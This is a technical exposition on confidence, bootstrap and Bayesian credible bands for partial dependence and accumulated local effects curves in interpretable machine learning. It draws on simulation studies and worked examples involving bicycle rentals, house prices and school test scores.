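$$\widehat{\text{Var}}_{\text{fixed}}(v) = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\hat f(v, x_{i,\text{other}}) - \widehat{PD}(v)\right)^2$$

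The 95% interval extends a certain number of standard errors to each side. That number comes from the t-distribution, which resembles the bell curve but has heavier tails because the variance is itself an estimate.

In the bicycle example, the four predictions at 25° were 150, 350, 350 and 350. They average 300, with a standard deviation of 100 and a standard error of 50. The multiplier for four rows is 3.18, so the interval runs from 141 to 459. With 400 days in the same mix of wet and dry, it would run from about 291 to 309. That interval is a precise estimate of this model's average prediction, but it doesn't measure how different the model would be if it had been trained on another 400 days.

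To include that uncertainty, the analyst splits the data at random into training rows and held-out rows, trains a model on the first part, computes its PD curve on the second, and repeats this $m$ times with new splits. The estimate is the average of the $m$ curves:

$$\overline{PD}(v) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{d=1}^{m}\widehat{PD}_d(v)$$

The curves differ because the training rows change and because the held-out rows change, so their spread reflects both model variance and estimation variance.

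Auditing a model requires the band for the fixed model, while scientific inference requires the refits. The same distinction exists for prediction error. *Constructing Confidence Intervals for "the" Generalization Error* (Schulz-Kümpel, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) separates the error of one trained model from the expected error of a learner on datasets of a given size, and notes that people often propose intervals without specifying which error they mean. The difference can be substantial for flexible learners such as random forests when there are many features.

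The average curve also describes models trained on less data than the analyst has. With 1,000 rows and 80/20 splits, it estimates the average curve of models trained on 800 rows. If the learner's bias shrinks with more data, a final model trained on all 1,000 rows may have a slightly better curve than the average.

### Correcting for shared rows

If the analyst collected a new dataset for each of the $m$ refits, the curves would be independent, and the variance of their average would be the variance of the curves divided by $m$. Refits on one dataset share rows, so they are more alike than independent refits, and dividing by $m$ makes the band too narrow.

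Nadeau and Bengio (2003), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, had already worked on this problem for estimates of prediction error. Molnar and colleagues borrowed their correction:

$$\widehat{\text{Var}}\left(\overline{PD}(v)\right) = \left(\frac{1}{m} + \frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}\right) S^2(v)$$

Here $S^2(v)$ is the variance of the $m$ curve heights around their average, with a divisor of $m-1$, and $n_{\text{train}}$ and $n_{\text{test}}$ are the numbers of training and held-out rows in each split. The interval is

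$$\overline{PD}(v) \pm t_{m-1}\sqrt{\widehat{\text{Var}}\left(\overline{PD}(v)\right)}$$

with $t_{m-1}$ the multiplier from the t-distribution with $m-1$ degrees of freedom.

The extra term comes from a short argument. Suppose that each height has variance $\sigma^2$ and that any two heights have correlation $\rho$. The variance of their average is then

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{m}\right)$$

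The spread of the heights, however, is smaller than $\sigma^2$. An error that all the refits share moves every curve in the same direction and does not push them apart, so $S^2$ is on average only $\sigma^2(1-\rho)$. Writing the variance of the average in terms of $S^2$ gives a factor of

$$\frac{1}{m} + \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$$

The correlation $\rho$ is unknown and hard to estimate. Nadeau and Bengio replaced it with $n_{\text{test}}/(n_{\text{train}}+n_{\text{test}})$, which they call naive. This substitution turns the last fraction into $n_{\text{test}}/n_{\text{train}}$. The substitute would be the right correlation if the choice of training rows made no difference and two results were correlated only because their held-out sets shared rows.

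Suppose an analyst refits a bicycle model 15 times on 80/20 splits, and the curve's heights at 25° average 300 with a standard deviation of 10. Without the correction, the factor is 1/15, or 0.067, the standard error is 2.6, and the interval runs from about 294 to 306. With it, the factor is 0.067 + 0.25 = 0.317, the standard error is 5.6, and the interval runs from 288 to 312. The correction makes the interval about 2.2 times as wide, since $\sqrt{0.317/0.067} \approx 2.2$.

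The correction also limits how narrow the interval can get. Without it, an analyst could make the band as narrow as they liked by training more models on the same data, because $1/m$ goes to zero as $m$ grows. A longer AutoML run can narrow a Rashomon profile in much the same way. With the correction and 80/20 splits, the interval extends at least about 0.98 standard deviations to each side, or 9.8 rentals in this example.

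### What the interval assumes

The interval describes the true curve only if the learner is unbiased, meaning that its predictions, averaged over all the datasets it might have trained on, are correct for every combination of features. Molnar and colleagues prove that the average PD curve of such a learner equals the true curve. This holds because a PD curve is an average of predictions, and the order of averaging does not matter.

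Few learners meet this condition. Regularization, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely, reduces variance but adds some bias. Molnar and colleagues call the assumption critical and difficult to test. It is especially doubtful for combinations of feature values that are missing from the data. When discussing feature importance in the preprint, they point out that the data cannot show whether a model is right in such regions. PD curves also average over these combinations whenever features depend on each other.

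The t-distribution also requires the curve heights to be roughly normally distributed, and widening the interval does not help if they aren't. *Non-normal Limits and Joint Calibration of Cross-fitted Heterogeneity Tests* (2026) examines a family of tests that also reuse overlapping training sets, and finds that no variance correction fixes a distribution that does not become normal in large samples. In one of its cases, the correction makes the variance too large when there are few splits and too small when there are many.

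Some assumption about the overlap is unavoidable. Bengio and Grandvalet (2003), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, proved a related result for cross-validation, which splits the data into $K$ parts and holds out each in turn. They showed that no formula estimates the variance of the cross-validation estimate correctly on average for all distributions of the data.

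### How often the intervals cover their target

Molnar and colleagues tested the intervals on data from two formulas. One is linear, and its outcome is $x_1 - x_2$ plus noise. The other includes a square root, a product of two features and a small squared term. All features are uniform between 0 and 1, and the noise has a variance of 1. They refitted a linear model, a regression tree and a random forest 15 times each.

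The training rows were drawn by bootstrap or by subsampling. The bootstrap draws as many rows as the dataset has, with replacement, which leaves out about 36.8% of the original rows. Subsampling takes 63.2% of the rows without replacement. The table gives the average coverage of nominal 95% intervals with 1,000 rows.

| Formula | Learner | Bootstrap, uncorrected | Bootstrap, corrected | Subsampling, uncorrected | Subsampling, corrected |
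|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Linear model | 41% | 89% | 33% | 80% |
| Linear | Random forest | 38% | 87% | 35% | 83% |
| Linear | Single tree | 57% | 96% | 48% | 91% |
| Nonlinear | Linear model | 41% | 89% | 33% | 81% |
| Nonlinear | Random forest | 38% | 86% | 36% | 83% |
| Nonlinear | Single tree | 59% | 97% | 51% | 94% |

With 100 rows, every figure was within three percentage points of these. When each refit had a completely new dataset, coverage was 95% in all cases, so the shortfall comes from the shared rows.

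The correction is clearly worth using, but in most of these cases a nominal 95% interval still misses the learner's average curve more than 10% of the time. Because the target is that average curve, the linear model does as well on the nonlinear formula as on the linear one, even though a straight line cannot follow a square root.

The correlation that the correction assumes between refits explains the size of the shortfall, by a calculation that is not in the paper. With 63.2% of the rows used for training, the correction assumes a correlation of 0.37. But the noise in these tests is large compared with the effects of the features, so the curves vary mostly because of the training rows. A linear model's estimates behave roughly like averages over those rows, and the averages of two random training sets of this size have a correlation of 0.63. Allowing for the held-out rows lowers the correlation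 for the linear formula to about 0.6. At that correlation, the expected coverage is 33% without the correction and 80% with it, which matches the published results for the linear model with subsampling. Single trees do better, probably because small changes in the data alter them so much that overlapping samples give less similar curves.

A further simulation by Molnar and colleagues is consistent with this explanation. Its five features have straight-line effects, and the noise is much lower, with a standard deviation one-fifth that of the signal. The curves therefore vary mainly with which rows are held out, as the correction assumes. Corrected intervals from subsampling covered the true curve 95% of the time for the linear model and 95–97% for a Gaussian process, a flexible learner that also estimates its own uncertainty. Intervals from the linear model's own standard errors, which leave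 out the variation from averaging over rows, covered it only about 35% of the time.

With 80/20 splits, the larger training sets overlap more, which raises the correlation between refits, but the correction falls from 0.58 to 0.25. The same calculation for the linear formula with 1,000 rows predicts coverage of about 55%, even after the interval has become 2.2 times as wide. If a curve varied only because of its training rows, the right term would be $n_{\text{train}}/n_{\text{test}}$, which is 4 for these splits. Nobody appears to have tested 80/20 splits for PD curves, but the low predicted coverage is a reason to prefer splits closer to those in the published tests.

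More refits do not solve the problem. When Molnar and colleagues raised the number of refits from 2 to 30, the intervals became narrower and coverage got worse. They recommend about 15. With fewer than ten, the intervals were wide and the average curve was unstable, and beyond 20 the width hardly changed. In tests on prediction error, Nadeau and Bengio likewise found that using more than 15 splits added little statistical power.

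*xplainfi* (2026) presents an R package that offers the correction for feature importance, a measure of how much a model's error grows when the analyst scrambles one feature. It recommends about 15 subsamples and cautions that coverage remains imperfect. Nested cross-validation is a more careful alternative that runs further rounds of cross-validation inside the training data to estimate how much the results vary. *Cross-validation* (2021) develops it for prediction error and gives an example in which ordinary intervals are too narrow by a factor of about 1.6. Molnar and colleagues consider the approach promising for PD curves but estimate that it takes up to 1,000 times more computation.

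### The heart-disease curve again

The researcher with 918 patients had one random forest, and its curve of predicted risk against age had a small bump. Molnar and colleagues retrain the forest 15 times on resampled patients from her data. The band around the average of the 15 curves is wider than the band for the single forest. The average curve and the single forest's curve both rise with age, and steeply around 55, so that part of her conclusion still holds.

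The bump is mostly smoothed out in the average curve, and Molnar and colleagues attribute it partly to the uncertainty of fitting a model. (The paper first places the bump at about 55 and later at about 50.) A band for the single forest could not have revealed this, because it reflects only the variation from choosing which rows to average over. Adding patients to that average would have narrowed the band around the bump and made the bump look more certain.

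Her variant of the PD curve needs another model to generate typical values of the other features at each age. She fits that model once, and Molnar and colleagues note that even the wider band ignores the model's errors.

In the preprint, Molnar and colleagues instead trained a random forest on each of 15 bootstrap samples of 1,599 wines to predict quality. The curve for alcohol content varied most across refits at very low and very high alcohol levels. A band for a single forest was narrower and would have made the ends of the curve look more reliable than they are.

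### Separating the sources of error

Heiß and colleagues, writing in March 2026, built on the error analysis of Molnar and colleagues to derive a formula for the total error of a PD or ALE curve. At each feature value,

$$\text{mean squared error} = (\text{model bias} + \text{estimation bias})^2 + \text{model variance} + \text{estimation variance}$$

For PD, model bias equals the bias of the model's predictions, averaged over the other features. Errors in opposite directions can cancel, so a learner with biased predictions can still have an accurate PD curve. For ALE, model bias depends on the bias in the changes that the model predicts across each interval. A model whose predictions are all too high by the same amount has no bias in its ALE curve.

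Estimation bias comes from computing the curve on a limited set of rows. For PD it is zero if the rows are held out, but training rows could introduce some because the model was fitted to them. Bias in ALE can also come from the finite width of its intervals, which makes the curve approximate between their edges, and from intervals that contain no rows.

For PD, model variance at a given feature value is at most the variance of the individual predictions there, averaged over the other features, because averaging the predictions can cancel some of the disagreement between refits but cannot add to it.

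Estimation variance for PD is the variance of the individual predictions divided by the number of rows. If the analyst shifts each curve to average zero, only interactions contribute to this variance. The slope of the bicycle model's curve depends on the share of wet days only because rain changes the effect of temperature. If rain removed 50 rentals at every temperature, the slope would be the same for any set of days, and the estimation variance of the shifted curve would be zero. For ALE, too, the changes within an interval vary between rows only if there are interactions, but each interval uses only its own rows. With $K$ equally filled intervals, the variance is therefore proportional to $K/n$ instead of $1/n$.

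### Training rows, held-out rows or cross-validation

Analysts disagree about which rows to average over. Training rows are more numerous, but the model may have overfitted them, meaning that it has learned their accidental features. Heiß and colleagues tested the choice on three formulas:

- a short formula, $x_1 + x_2^2/2 + x_1x_2$, whose two features have a correlation of 0.9
- the Friedman1 formula, a standard test case with five independent features that matter
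- a physics formula for the interference of two waves

Each dataset also had two features with no effect, and either 1,250 or 10,000 rows.

The two learners were a generalized additive model (GAM), which here adds up a smooth curve for each feature and a surface for each pair of features, and XGBoost, a gradient boosting program. Heiß and colleagues ran each learner once with tuned settings and once with settings chosen to make it overfit. They computed every curve in three ways: by training on all the rows and averaging over the same rows, by training on 80% and averaging over the other 20%, and by five-fold cross-validation, which averages five curves, each from a different held-out fifth.

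They repeated each combination 30 times with new data and compared the curves with the true curve at 100 grid values. To isolate estimation variance, they held each trained model fixed and recomputed its curve on 30 new datasets.

The bias from using training rows was negligible for PD, even in overfitted models, and the number of rows mattered more. The table gives the total variance of XGBoost's curve for $x_1$, using the formula with correlated features and 1,250 rows.

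| Curve | Settings | Training rows | Held-out 20% | Cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PD | Tuned | 0.011 | 0.012 | 0.009 |
| PD | Overfitted | 0.082 | 0.086 | 0.051 |
| ALE | Tuned | 0.009 | 0.026 | 0.008 |
| ALE | Overfitted | 0.101 | 0.528 | 0.152 |

Holding out rows does little harm to PD estimates, but it multiplies the variance of ALE estimates by three with tuned settings and by five with overfitted ones. The 250 held-out rows are spread over about 100 intervals, so a typical interval contains two or three rows and about eight contain none. With small datasets, ALE curves from held-out rows were often more biased as well.

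Cross-validation usually gave the lowest variance, because it uses every row and averages five refits. Molnar and colleagues get the same benefit from 15 refits. Heiß and colleagues conclude that averaging over training rows is safe in practice, and that cross-validation is the better choice when a model might be overfitted. They tested only two kinds of learner and a handful of features, so their advice about training rows is less certain to hold for problems with hundreds of features.

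A band for one fixed model can also leave out most of the variance. For $x_1$ in the Friedman1 formula, with tuned XGBoost and training rows, model variance accounts for 0.0209 of the total variance of 0.0217, so a band based on estimation variance alone would be about a fifth as wide as one that included both.

### A narrow band around the wrong curve

One of the tuned XGBoost results was too biased for more rows or more refits to correct. In the formula with correlated features, the true PD curve for $x_1$ is a straight line with a slope of 1. With 1,250 rows and held-out data, XGBoost's curve had an average bias of 0.54 (root mean square over the grid), while its standard deviation between repetitions was only 0.11.

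An interval of 1.96 standard deviations around one such curve would extend 0.22 to each side, and one around the average of 15 refits on independent datasets would extend only 0.06. Both are much smaller than the typical distance to the true curve. The refits are similar because they share the same error, so an analyst with real data would see a smooth curve with a narrow band and have no reason to doubt it.

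With more data, the band narrowed faster than the bias shrank. At 10,000 rows, the standard deviation had fallen to 0.065, but the bias was still 0.42. This made the bias more than six times the standard deviation, up from nearly five times in the smaller datasets.

The likely cause is the correlation of 0.9. Almost no rows have a high $x_1$ and a low $x_2$, but the PD curve at a high $x_1$ averages over every value of $x_2$, including the low ones. In such empty regions, boosted trees repeat the predictions of the nearest rows, whereas the real relation keeps changing. The ALE curve for the same learner uses only predictions close to the data, and its bias was 0.15.

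The tuned GAM had a mean squared error of 0.009 for this PD curve, against 0.30 for XGBoost, because its smooth terms and pairwise surfaces suit the formula well. An analyst who refitted both learners would therefore see two fairly narrow bands, well apart over much of the range. The gap would show that the spread between refits of one learner was a poor guide to the total error, but not which band was right.

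### Filling in missing values

Analysts often fill gaps in a dataset with estimated values before training, a step called imputation. These values are uncertain, but a learner treats them as measured data. *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (Golchian and Wright, 2025) tests how this affects the refit intervals for PD curves and for two measures of feature importance.

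Single imputation fills each gap once. Multiple imputation creates several completed datasets with different plausible values, repeats the whole analysis on each and pools the results by a formula known as Rubin's rules. With $M$ completed datasets,

$$\text{total variance} = \text{average variance within datasets} + \left(1 + \frac{1}{M}\right) \times \text{variance between datasets}$$

In the bicycle example, the corrected standard error at 25° was 5.6, a variance of about 31.7. Suppose the analyst has 20 completed datasets, and their average curves have a standard deviation of 4 at 25°. The total variance is then 31.7 + 1.05 × 16 = 48.5, so the standard error rises to 7.0 and the interval becomes about a quarter wider. With single imputation the second term disappears, because there is no other completed dataset to compare with.

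Golchian and Wright generated datasets of 1,000 rows from the two formulas of Molnar and colleagues, but with correlated, normally distributed features. They deleted 10%, 20% or 40% of the values, either completely at random or in ways that depended on other features or on the missing values themselves. They compared two single imputation methods with two versions of multiple imputation:

- **Mean imputation** puts the feature's average in every gap.
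- **MissForest** predicts each missing value once with random forests.
- **MICE** (multivariate imputation by chained equations) predicts each incomplete feature from the others in turn and produces several completed datasets. One version copies observed values from similar rows, and the other uses random forests.

They then trained linear models and XGBoost on up to 20 resamples of each completed dataset, and repeated the experiment 1,000 times. As in the earlier coverage tests, the target was the learner's average curve, which here came from complete data.

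Uncorrected intervals did poorly with every method. With the correction, multiple imputation usually came close to 95% coverage, while single imputation gave intervals that were too narrow. The imputed values caused very little bias in the PD curves, so the problem with single imputation there was mostly the width of the band. All the methods did considerably worse for the linear model's PD curves when a value's own size affected whether it was missing. The results for the nonlinear formula deserve some caution, because the published formula includes the square root of $1 - x_2$, which is undefined for about one row in six when $x_2$ is normally distributed. The paper does not explain how the simulation handled those rows.

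Multiple imputation often had higher coverage than the complete data, even though deleting values cannot add information. According to Golchian and Wright, multiple imputation overestimates the variance and resampling underestimates it, so the two errors often cancelled in their tests. They warn that the errors may not cancel elsewhere. Good coverage in these simulations is therefore weaker evidence for the combined method than if each part were accurate on its own.

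They also deleted 40% of the values, completely at random, from the 1,599 wines in the earlier example and trained XGBoost 15 times on each completed dataset. With 40 imputations by MICE, the curve for alcohol stayed close to the complete-data curve, and the band widened at most alcohol levels. Mean imputation moved the curve away from the complete-data result at very low and very high alcohol levels, and it made the band narrower than it had been before any data were missing. Replacing extreme values with the average removes real variation from the data, so the refits agree more closely.

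## Bootstrapping slopes and accumulated local effects

The refit intervals of Molnar and colleagues describe an average of about 15 curves and need a correction because the refits share rows. A more direct approach is to retrain the model on many resamples of the data and use the spread of the curves as the band. *Explaining Machine Learning by Bootstrapping Partial Marginal Effects and Shapley Values* (Cook, Modig and Palmer, 2024), a US Federal Reserve working paper, does this for the slopes of PD curves. *Statistical inference using machine learning and classical techniques* (Okoli, 2023) does it for ALE curves.

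### The slope of a PD curve

Economists usually summarise a regression by its coefficients, which are slopes. Cook and colleagues define the partial marginal effect (PME) of a feature as the slope of its PD curve:

$$\text{PME}(v) = \frac{d}{dv}\,PD(v) \approx \frac{\widehat{PD}(v+h) - \widehat{PD}(v)}{h}$$

Here $h$ is the distance between neighbouring grid values. In the bicycle example, the PME is 8 rentals per degree.

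In a linear regression, the PME equals the coefficient. The prediction is $\beta v$ plus terms that involve only the other features. Averaging over the rows leaves $\beta v$ alone and turns the other terms into a constant:

$$\widehat{PD}(v) = \beta v + \text{constant}$$

The slope is therefore $\beta$ at every value of $v$, so an analyst can compare a regression coefficient with the slope of a neural network in the same units.

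The equality holds column by column, which can mislead when one column is computed from others. Cook and colleagues' model of house prices has a column for bedrooms and another for bedrooms multiplied by bathrooms. The PME for bedrooms is about +1.4% of the price per bedroom, but it is calculated with the product column held fixed, so it applies only to a house with no bathrooms. With two bathrooms, the effect of an extra bedroom is 0.0142 − 2 × 0.0150 = −0.0158, a loss of about 1.6%. Cook and colleagues note that the PME needs adjusting in such cases.

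### The bootstrap steps

1. Draw a bootstrap sample of the rows, keeping each row's features and outcome together.
2. Train the learner on this resample.
3. Compute the PD curve at equally spaced values of the feature, averaging over the resampled rows.
4. Calculate the slope between neighbouring values.
5. Repeat many times. The spread of the slopes at each value gives a standard error and a pointwise 95% interval.

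The paper does not state how many resamples it used. More resamples make the edges of the band steadier but do not narrow it, because the procedure does not divide the spread by the number of refits. The band estimates how much one model's slope would change if the analyst collected a new dataset of the same size. It assumes that the rows are independent. Like the other refit methods, it leaves out bias.

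Linear regression provides a check on the bootstrap because its standard errors can also be calculated with a formula. For floor area, the formula gives 0.00000945 and the bootstrap gives 0.00000928. The two differ by at most about 12% across the nine coefficients that Cook and colleagues compare. They report no such check for the other models, which have no simple formula.

### House prices in Ames, Iowa

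The study uses nearly 3,000 house sales from 2006 to 2010. The outcome is the logarithm of the price, so a slope of 0.01 means the price rises about 1% for each one-unit increase in the feature. The features include floor area, rooms, age, lot size, garage area, fireplaces and neighbourhood. Cook and colleagues trained five models, including a support vector machine (SVM), which here fits a smooth, flexible function. The table gives each model's R², the share of the variation in log prices that its predictions account for.

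| Model | R² on training rows | R² on held-out rows |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.847 | 0.837 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.897 | 0.842 |
| Random forest | 0.979 | 0.841 |
| SVM | 0.914 | 0.839 |
| Neural network | 0.887 | 0.808 |

Converted to typical errors, the first four models' results on held-out rows are within 2% of each other, so all four would pass the 5% rule for a Rashomon set. The neural network's error is about 10% above the lowest.

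All the models predict higher prices for larger houses. In the regression, an extra 100 square feet adds about 2.4% at any size. The SVM's slope peaks at about 2.5% near 2,000 square feet and then falls, reaching roughly zero above 5,000. The neural network's slope is also positive over nearly the whole range. Cook and colleagues point out that the shape of this effect differs more between models than that of any other effect they compare.

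The flexible models' curves are more alike for age and lot size. The regression lowers the predicted price by 0.24% for each year of age. In the SVM, a house loses about 0.4% a year for its first 25 years, and the slope then shrinks to near zero at 80 years. The neural network's predicted price also falls fastest when a house is young, and the PD curves of the two tree-based models drop steeply until about 35 years. For lot size, the smooth models' slopes fall to about zero near 15,000 square feet, and the tree-based curves level off at around 12,000. A straight line cannot show these changes in slope, but the regression still predicts new prices almost as well as the best model.

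### Learners with jumps

Cook and colleagues found the slopes of the tree-based models too erratic to read easily. A tree's predictions are flat except for sudden jumps, and averaging many trees only partly smooths these jumps.

Suppose a tree predicts 200 rentals below 15° and 300 above. The slope is zero except between the two grid values on either side of 15°. The slope there is 100 rentals per degree if these values are 1° apart and 200 if they are half a degree apart, although the predictions are the same.

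The jump's location varies between resamples. If it lands in a particular gap in 10% of them, the middle 95% of the slopes there runs from 0 to 100, but if it lands there in only 2%, both ends of the interval are 0. Neither interval helps much in understanding how rentals change with temperature. Cook and colleagues suggest using a coarser grid, which is easier to read but less precise, or plotting the PD curve itself for such models.

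### Resampling rows or retraining the model

The edges of ALE intervals usually come from quantiles of the data, so each bootstrap resample would have different intervals and the curves would not line up. PD curves don't have this problem. Okoli's software sets the ALE intervals once, from the full dataset, and uses them for every resample.

A feature-effect curve can be bootstrapped in two ways. The data-only bootstrap keeps one trained model and resamples the rows used to draw the curve. The model bootstrap also retrains the model on each resample. In both cases, the band runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the bootstrapped curves at each value of the feature.

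The data-only version can miss nearly all of the uncertainty. The variance formula of Heiß and colleagues gives its band almost no width when the feature has no interactions in the model, as with floor area in the Ames regression. Yet the coefficient for floor area has a real standard error, all of which comes from retraining.

Okoli's main example is a GAM without interactions that predicts average mathematics scores in 160 schools. The data-only bands were mostly narrow, and retraining made them much wider. Okoli concludes that the data-only bootstrap greatly exaggerated the reliability of the curves. Since the model has no interactions, what little width the data-only bands had must have come from re-centring the curves and from intervals that were empty in some resamples.

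Okoli recommends retraining whenever a dataset is too small to split into training and test rows. As a rough guide, training needs at least 200 rows per feature, so five features would require 1,000 training rows and about 250 test rows. By this standard, most datasets with fewer than 2,000 rows are small. Okoli considers the data-only bootstrap sufficient for larger datasets, where the analyst has already cross-validated the model. *Package 'ale'*, the software's current manual, gives the same advice and adds that retraining is often infeasible for slow models on large datasets.

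Computing time is a good reason for this advice, but cross-validation isn't, because it measures how well a model predicts new rows, and the Ames models show that models with similar predictions can have different curves. In one test by Heiß and colleagues, with a tuned boosting model and 1,250 rows, about two-thirds of the variance of an ALE curve came from training. A data-only band would have been a little over half as wide as one that included both sources. More data reduces both, so the share from training is not necessarily small in a large dataset.

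The same caution applies to Okoli's second example, a random forest that predicts diamond prices. Okoli resampled the data 100 times without refitting the forest, and takes the nearly unchanged curves as evidence of stability. The result shows only that averaging over different diamonds barely changes the curves for that one forest.

### Deciding where an effect is more than noise

Cook and colleagues treat an effect as different from zero wherever the 95% interval for its slope excludes zero. Because the intervals are pointwise, some may exclude zero by chance when there are many grid values.

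Okoli instead compares the ALE curve with the curves of random features. According to the manual, the software finds a standard distribution that resembles the model's errors, draws a random feature from it, adds the feature to the data and retrains the model. It then records the highest and lowest points of the random feature's ALE curve. After 1,000 repetitions, it draws a grey band that 5% of the highest points lie above and 5% of the lowest points lie below. A real feature has an effect at a given value if its whole bootstrap interval there is outside the band.

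Okoli writes that 95% of random features stay entirely within the grey band, but with a separate 5% limit on each side, the share could be anywhere from 90% to 95%. One advantage of these limits over pointwise tests is that they come from the extremes of whole curves, so a finer grid gives a random feature few extra chances to cross them.

Exact limits require 1,000 extra rounds of training. If a user requests a bootstrap with otherwise default settings, the software replaces the original model with a linear one and uses 100 random features. According to the manual, the resulting p-values are unacceptable for publication, so an analyst who relies on the defaults has to redo the bootstrap before reporting a result.

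In the schools data, the grey band runs from about 12.2 to 13.6 points, around a median score of 12.9. The bootstrap intervals for average socioeconomic status are below the band for the ten schools with the lowest status and above it for a handful near the top. They overlap the band for 127 of the 160 schools, in the middle.

Status can still have an effect where the interval overlaps the grey band. Across those 127 schools, the ALE curve climbs from 11.3 to 14.3 points, a rise of about twice the height of the band. The test checks whether the curve's height at one value is unusual, and a rising curve has to pass through ordinary heights. A test of the slope might well find an effect in the middle. The verdict also switches back and forth at the edges of this region. At a status of −0.663 the interval overlaps the band, at −0.643 it is below, and at −0.591 it overlaps again, with one or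 two schools at each value. There is no reason to think that the real relation changes there.

### Few rows and repeated rows

Socioeconomic status has only 97 distinct values across the 160 schools. Okoli's software gave each value its own ALE interval, so most of the intervals listed in the paper contain one or two schools. When the bootstrap draws 160 schools with replacement, it misses any given school 37% of the time and both schools in a given pair 13% of the time. An empty interval has no average change to add to the curve, so the software must fill in a value, which affects every later height on the curve. An interval with ten schools would be empty in fewer than one resample in 10,000. The current version allows up to 1,000 intervals by default, so a lower limit is safer for small datasets.

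Repeated rows in a resample make cross-validation favour settings that overfit. With five folds, about 55% of the held-out rows have an exact copy among the training rows, so a model that memorises its training data will predict them very well. An analyst can avoid this by keeping all copies of a row in the same fold. Choosing the settings once, on the original data, also works, but the band then leaves out the uncertainty from tuning.

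Okoli's schools data, which include a pure noise feature added as a check, contain a possible sign of this. In a GAM, effective degrees of freedom measure how much each curve bends, with 1 meaning a straight line. The noise feature's curve averaged 6.8 over the retrained models, so the models were fitting elaborate curves to noise. Repeated rows may not be the only cause, because the paper does not give the figure for the original data and Okoli chose this random feature because it produced interesting results.

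The intervals and p-values also conflict for the noise feature. Its bootstrap intervals correctly overlap the grey band everywhere, but the p-values for the highest and lowest points of its curve are both reported as 0.000, which would normally indicate a very clear effect. The p-values are probably this low because the noise feature's extremes are averages over models trained on resamples, whose curves bend more, while the reference features come from models trained on the original rows. The intervals are therefore safer to rely on here.

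### One band for each family

Both methods put a band around one learner at a time. For a very large house in Ames, the regression estimates that an extra 100 square feet adds 2.4% to the price, with a 95% interval from about 2.2% to 2.5%. The SVM predicts equally well, but its estimate above 5,000 square feet is close to zero, far outside that interval. The choice of model matters far more here than the sampling error that the interval measures.

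Cook and colleagues suggest that when several machine-learning methods disagree on the shape of an effect, there may not be enough data yet. This warning is sensible, but it doesn't give the reader a combined estimate or an interval that accounts for the disagreement.

They also trained separate models on house sales around Boise, Idaho, in 2019 and 2021 to see how the pandemic had changed what buyers would pay for. The neural network and the boosting model had nearly the same R² for 2021, 0.786 and 0.792, and both indicate that newer houses had lost part of their premium. The loss affects houses built after about 1980 in the neural network, but only those built after about 2010 in the boosting model. A band around either model's curve does not include this 30-year difference.

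## Bayesian bands: weighting models by their probability

In the Ames data, an SVM and a linear regression predicted house prices equally well but disagreed about very large houses, and separate bands could not combine them. Bayesian methods can, because they give every candidate model a probability. The analyst starts with a prior, meaning the probabilities that the models have before the data come in. Bayes' rule then multiplies each prior probability by the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed outcomes if that model is right:

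$$p(\text{model} \mid \text{data}) \propto p(\text{data} \mid \text{model}) \times p(\text{model})$$

The result is the posterior distribution, a weighted set of plausible models. With a 5% tolerance, a Rashomon profile gives full weight to a model 4.9% worse than the best one and ignores a model 5.1% worse. In a posterior, the weight declines smoothly as the fit worsens, so no tolerance is needed. But the analyst has to choose a prior, which can affect the band.

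### Drawing tree ensembles

*BART* (Chipman, George and McCulloch, 2008) introduced Bayesian additive regression trees, which predict an outcome by adding up the contributions of many small trees, 200 by default. Each tree sorts rows into end groups, or leaves. The prior gives each tree an 83% chance of having two or three leaves and pulls each leaf's contribution towards zero so that no single tree dominates.

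There are far too many possible ensembles to list, so an algorithm draws a sample of them. It goes through the trees one at a time and proposes a small change to each, such as splitting a leaf or removing a split. The rule for accepting a change makes ensembles appear, in the long run, in proportion to their posterior probability. After a warm-up period, the analyst can turn the draws into a band:

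1. Save the whole ensemble after each pass through the trees.
2. Compute a PD curve for each saved ensemble, averaging over the rows as usual.
3. Average the curves to get the central line.
4. At each grid value, take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the heights.

With 1,000 draws, the interval at 25° runs roughly from the 25th lowest height to the 25th highest. More draws make the band's edges more stable but don't narrow it, as in the bootstrap of Cook and colleagues. Step 2 uses the same rows every time, so the band leaves out estimation variance.

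Chipman and colleagues tried this on 100 rows from the Friedman1 formula, in which only five of the ten features affect the outcome. The PD curves and their intervals, computed from 5,000 draws, correctly showed effects for those five features and none for the others. They measured coverage only for predictions at individual points. Over 200 repetitions, 90% intervals contained the true average outcome 87% of the time at training points and 93% of the time at new ones.

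Those figures do not apply to PD curves. Averaging over rows cancels errors that differ from row to row but keeps the errors that rows share, including the prior's pull towards the centre. Chipman and colleagues warn that this pull may be stronger at extreme feature values and reduce coverage there. If a curve flattens near the end of its range, the flattening may therefore be partly due to the prior.

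The prior can also produce effects where none exist. With 100 rows and an outcome of pure noise, the intervals for individual predictions contained zero or came close to it when there were 10 or 100 features. With 1,000 features, some intervals at training points were far from zero.

### What a credible band means

A 95% credible interval contains the true value with 95% probability, given the data, the prior and the model's other assumptions. A confidence interval from a single dataset does not support such a statement. The 95% probability can be misleading if the prior or other assumptions are wrong, and credible intervals are not guaranteed to contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples.

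BART assumes that the errors of different rows are independent. *BARTSIMP* (2023) extends BART to spatial data, where nearby places tend to have similar errors. In the paper's example, the two methods gave PD curves of similar shape for all six features, but ordinary BART's credible intervals were much narrower. The paper concludes that BART understates the uncertainty in this setting. BART probably does so because it counts neighbouring rows as separate evidence.

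The effect of the prior is easiest to see in simple models. In *Bayesian Simultaneous Credible Bands for Polynomial Regression*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) fitted quadratic and cubic curves with several priors. Informative priors narrowed the bands, most noticeably with 20 rows, and the differences faded as the sample grew to 200. With one standard uninformative prior, the credible band was identical to the ordinary confidence band at every sample size, so the same shaded region can have either interpretation.

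Like the earlier bands, the BART band is pointwise. Yang and colleagues found that a pointwise 95% credible band contained the whole curve with a probability of only about 0.81 for quadratics and 0.75 for cubics. They build a simultaneous band with a Bayesian version of the sup-t method, using a multiplier just large enough for 95% of the posterior draws to lie entirely inside the band. *Calibrated Bayesian Inference for Stochastic Intervention Effects* (2026) uses the same method for curves of treatment effects. The method would also work for BART, since every draw already supplies a complete PD curve.

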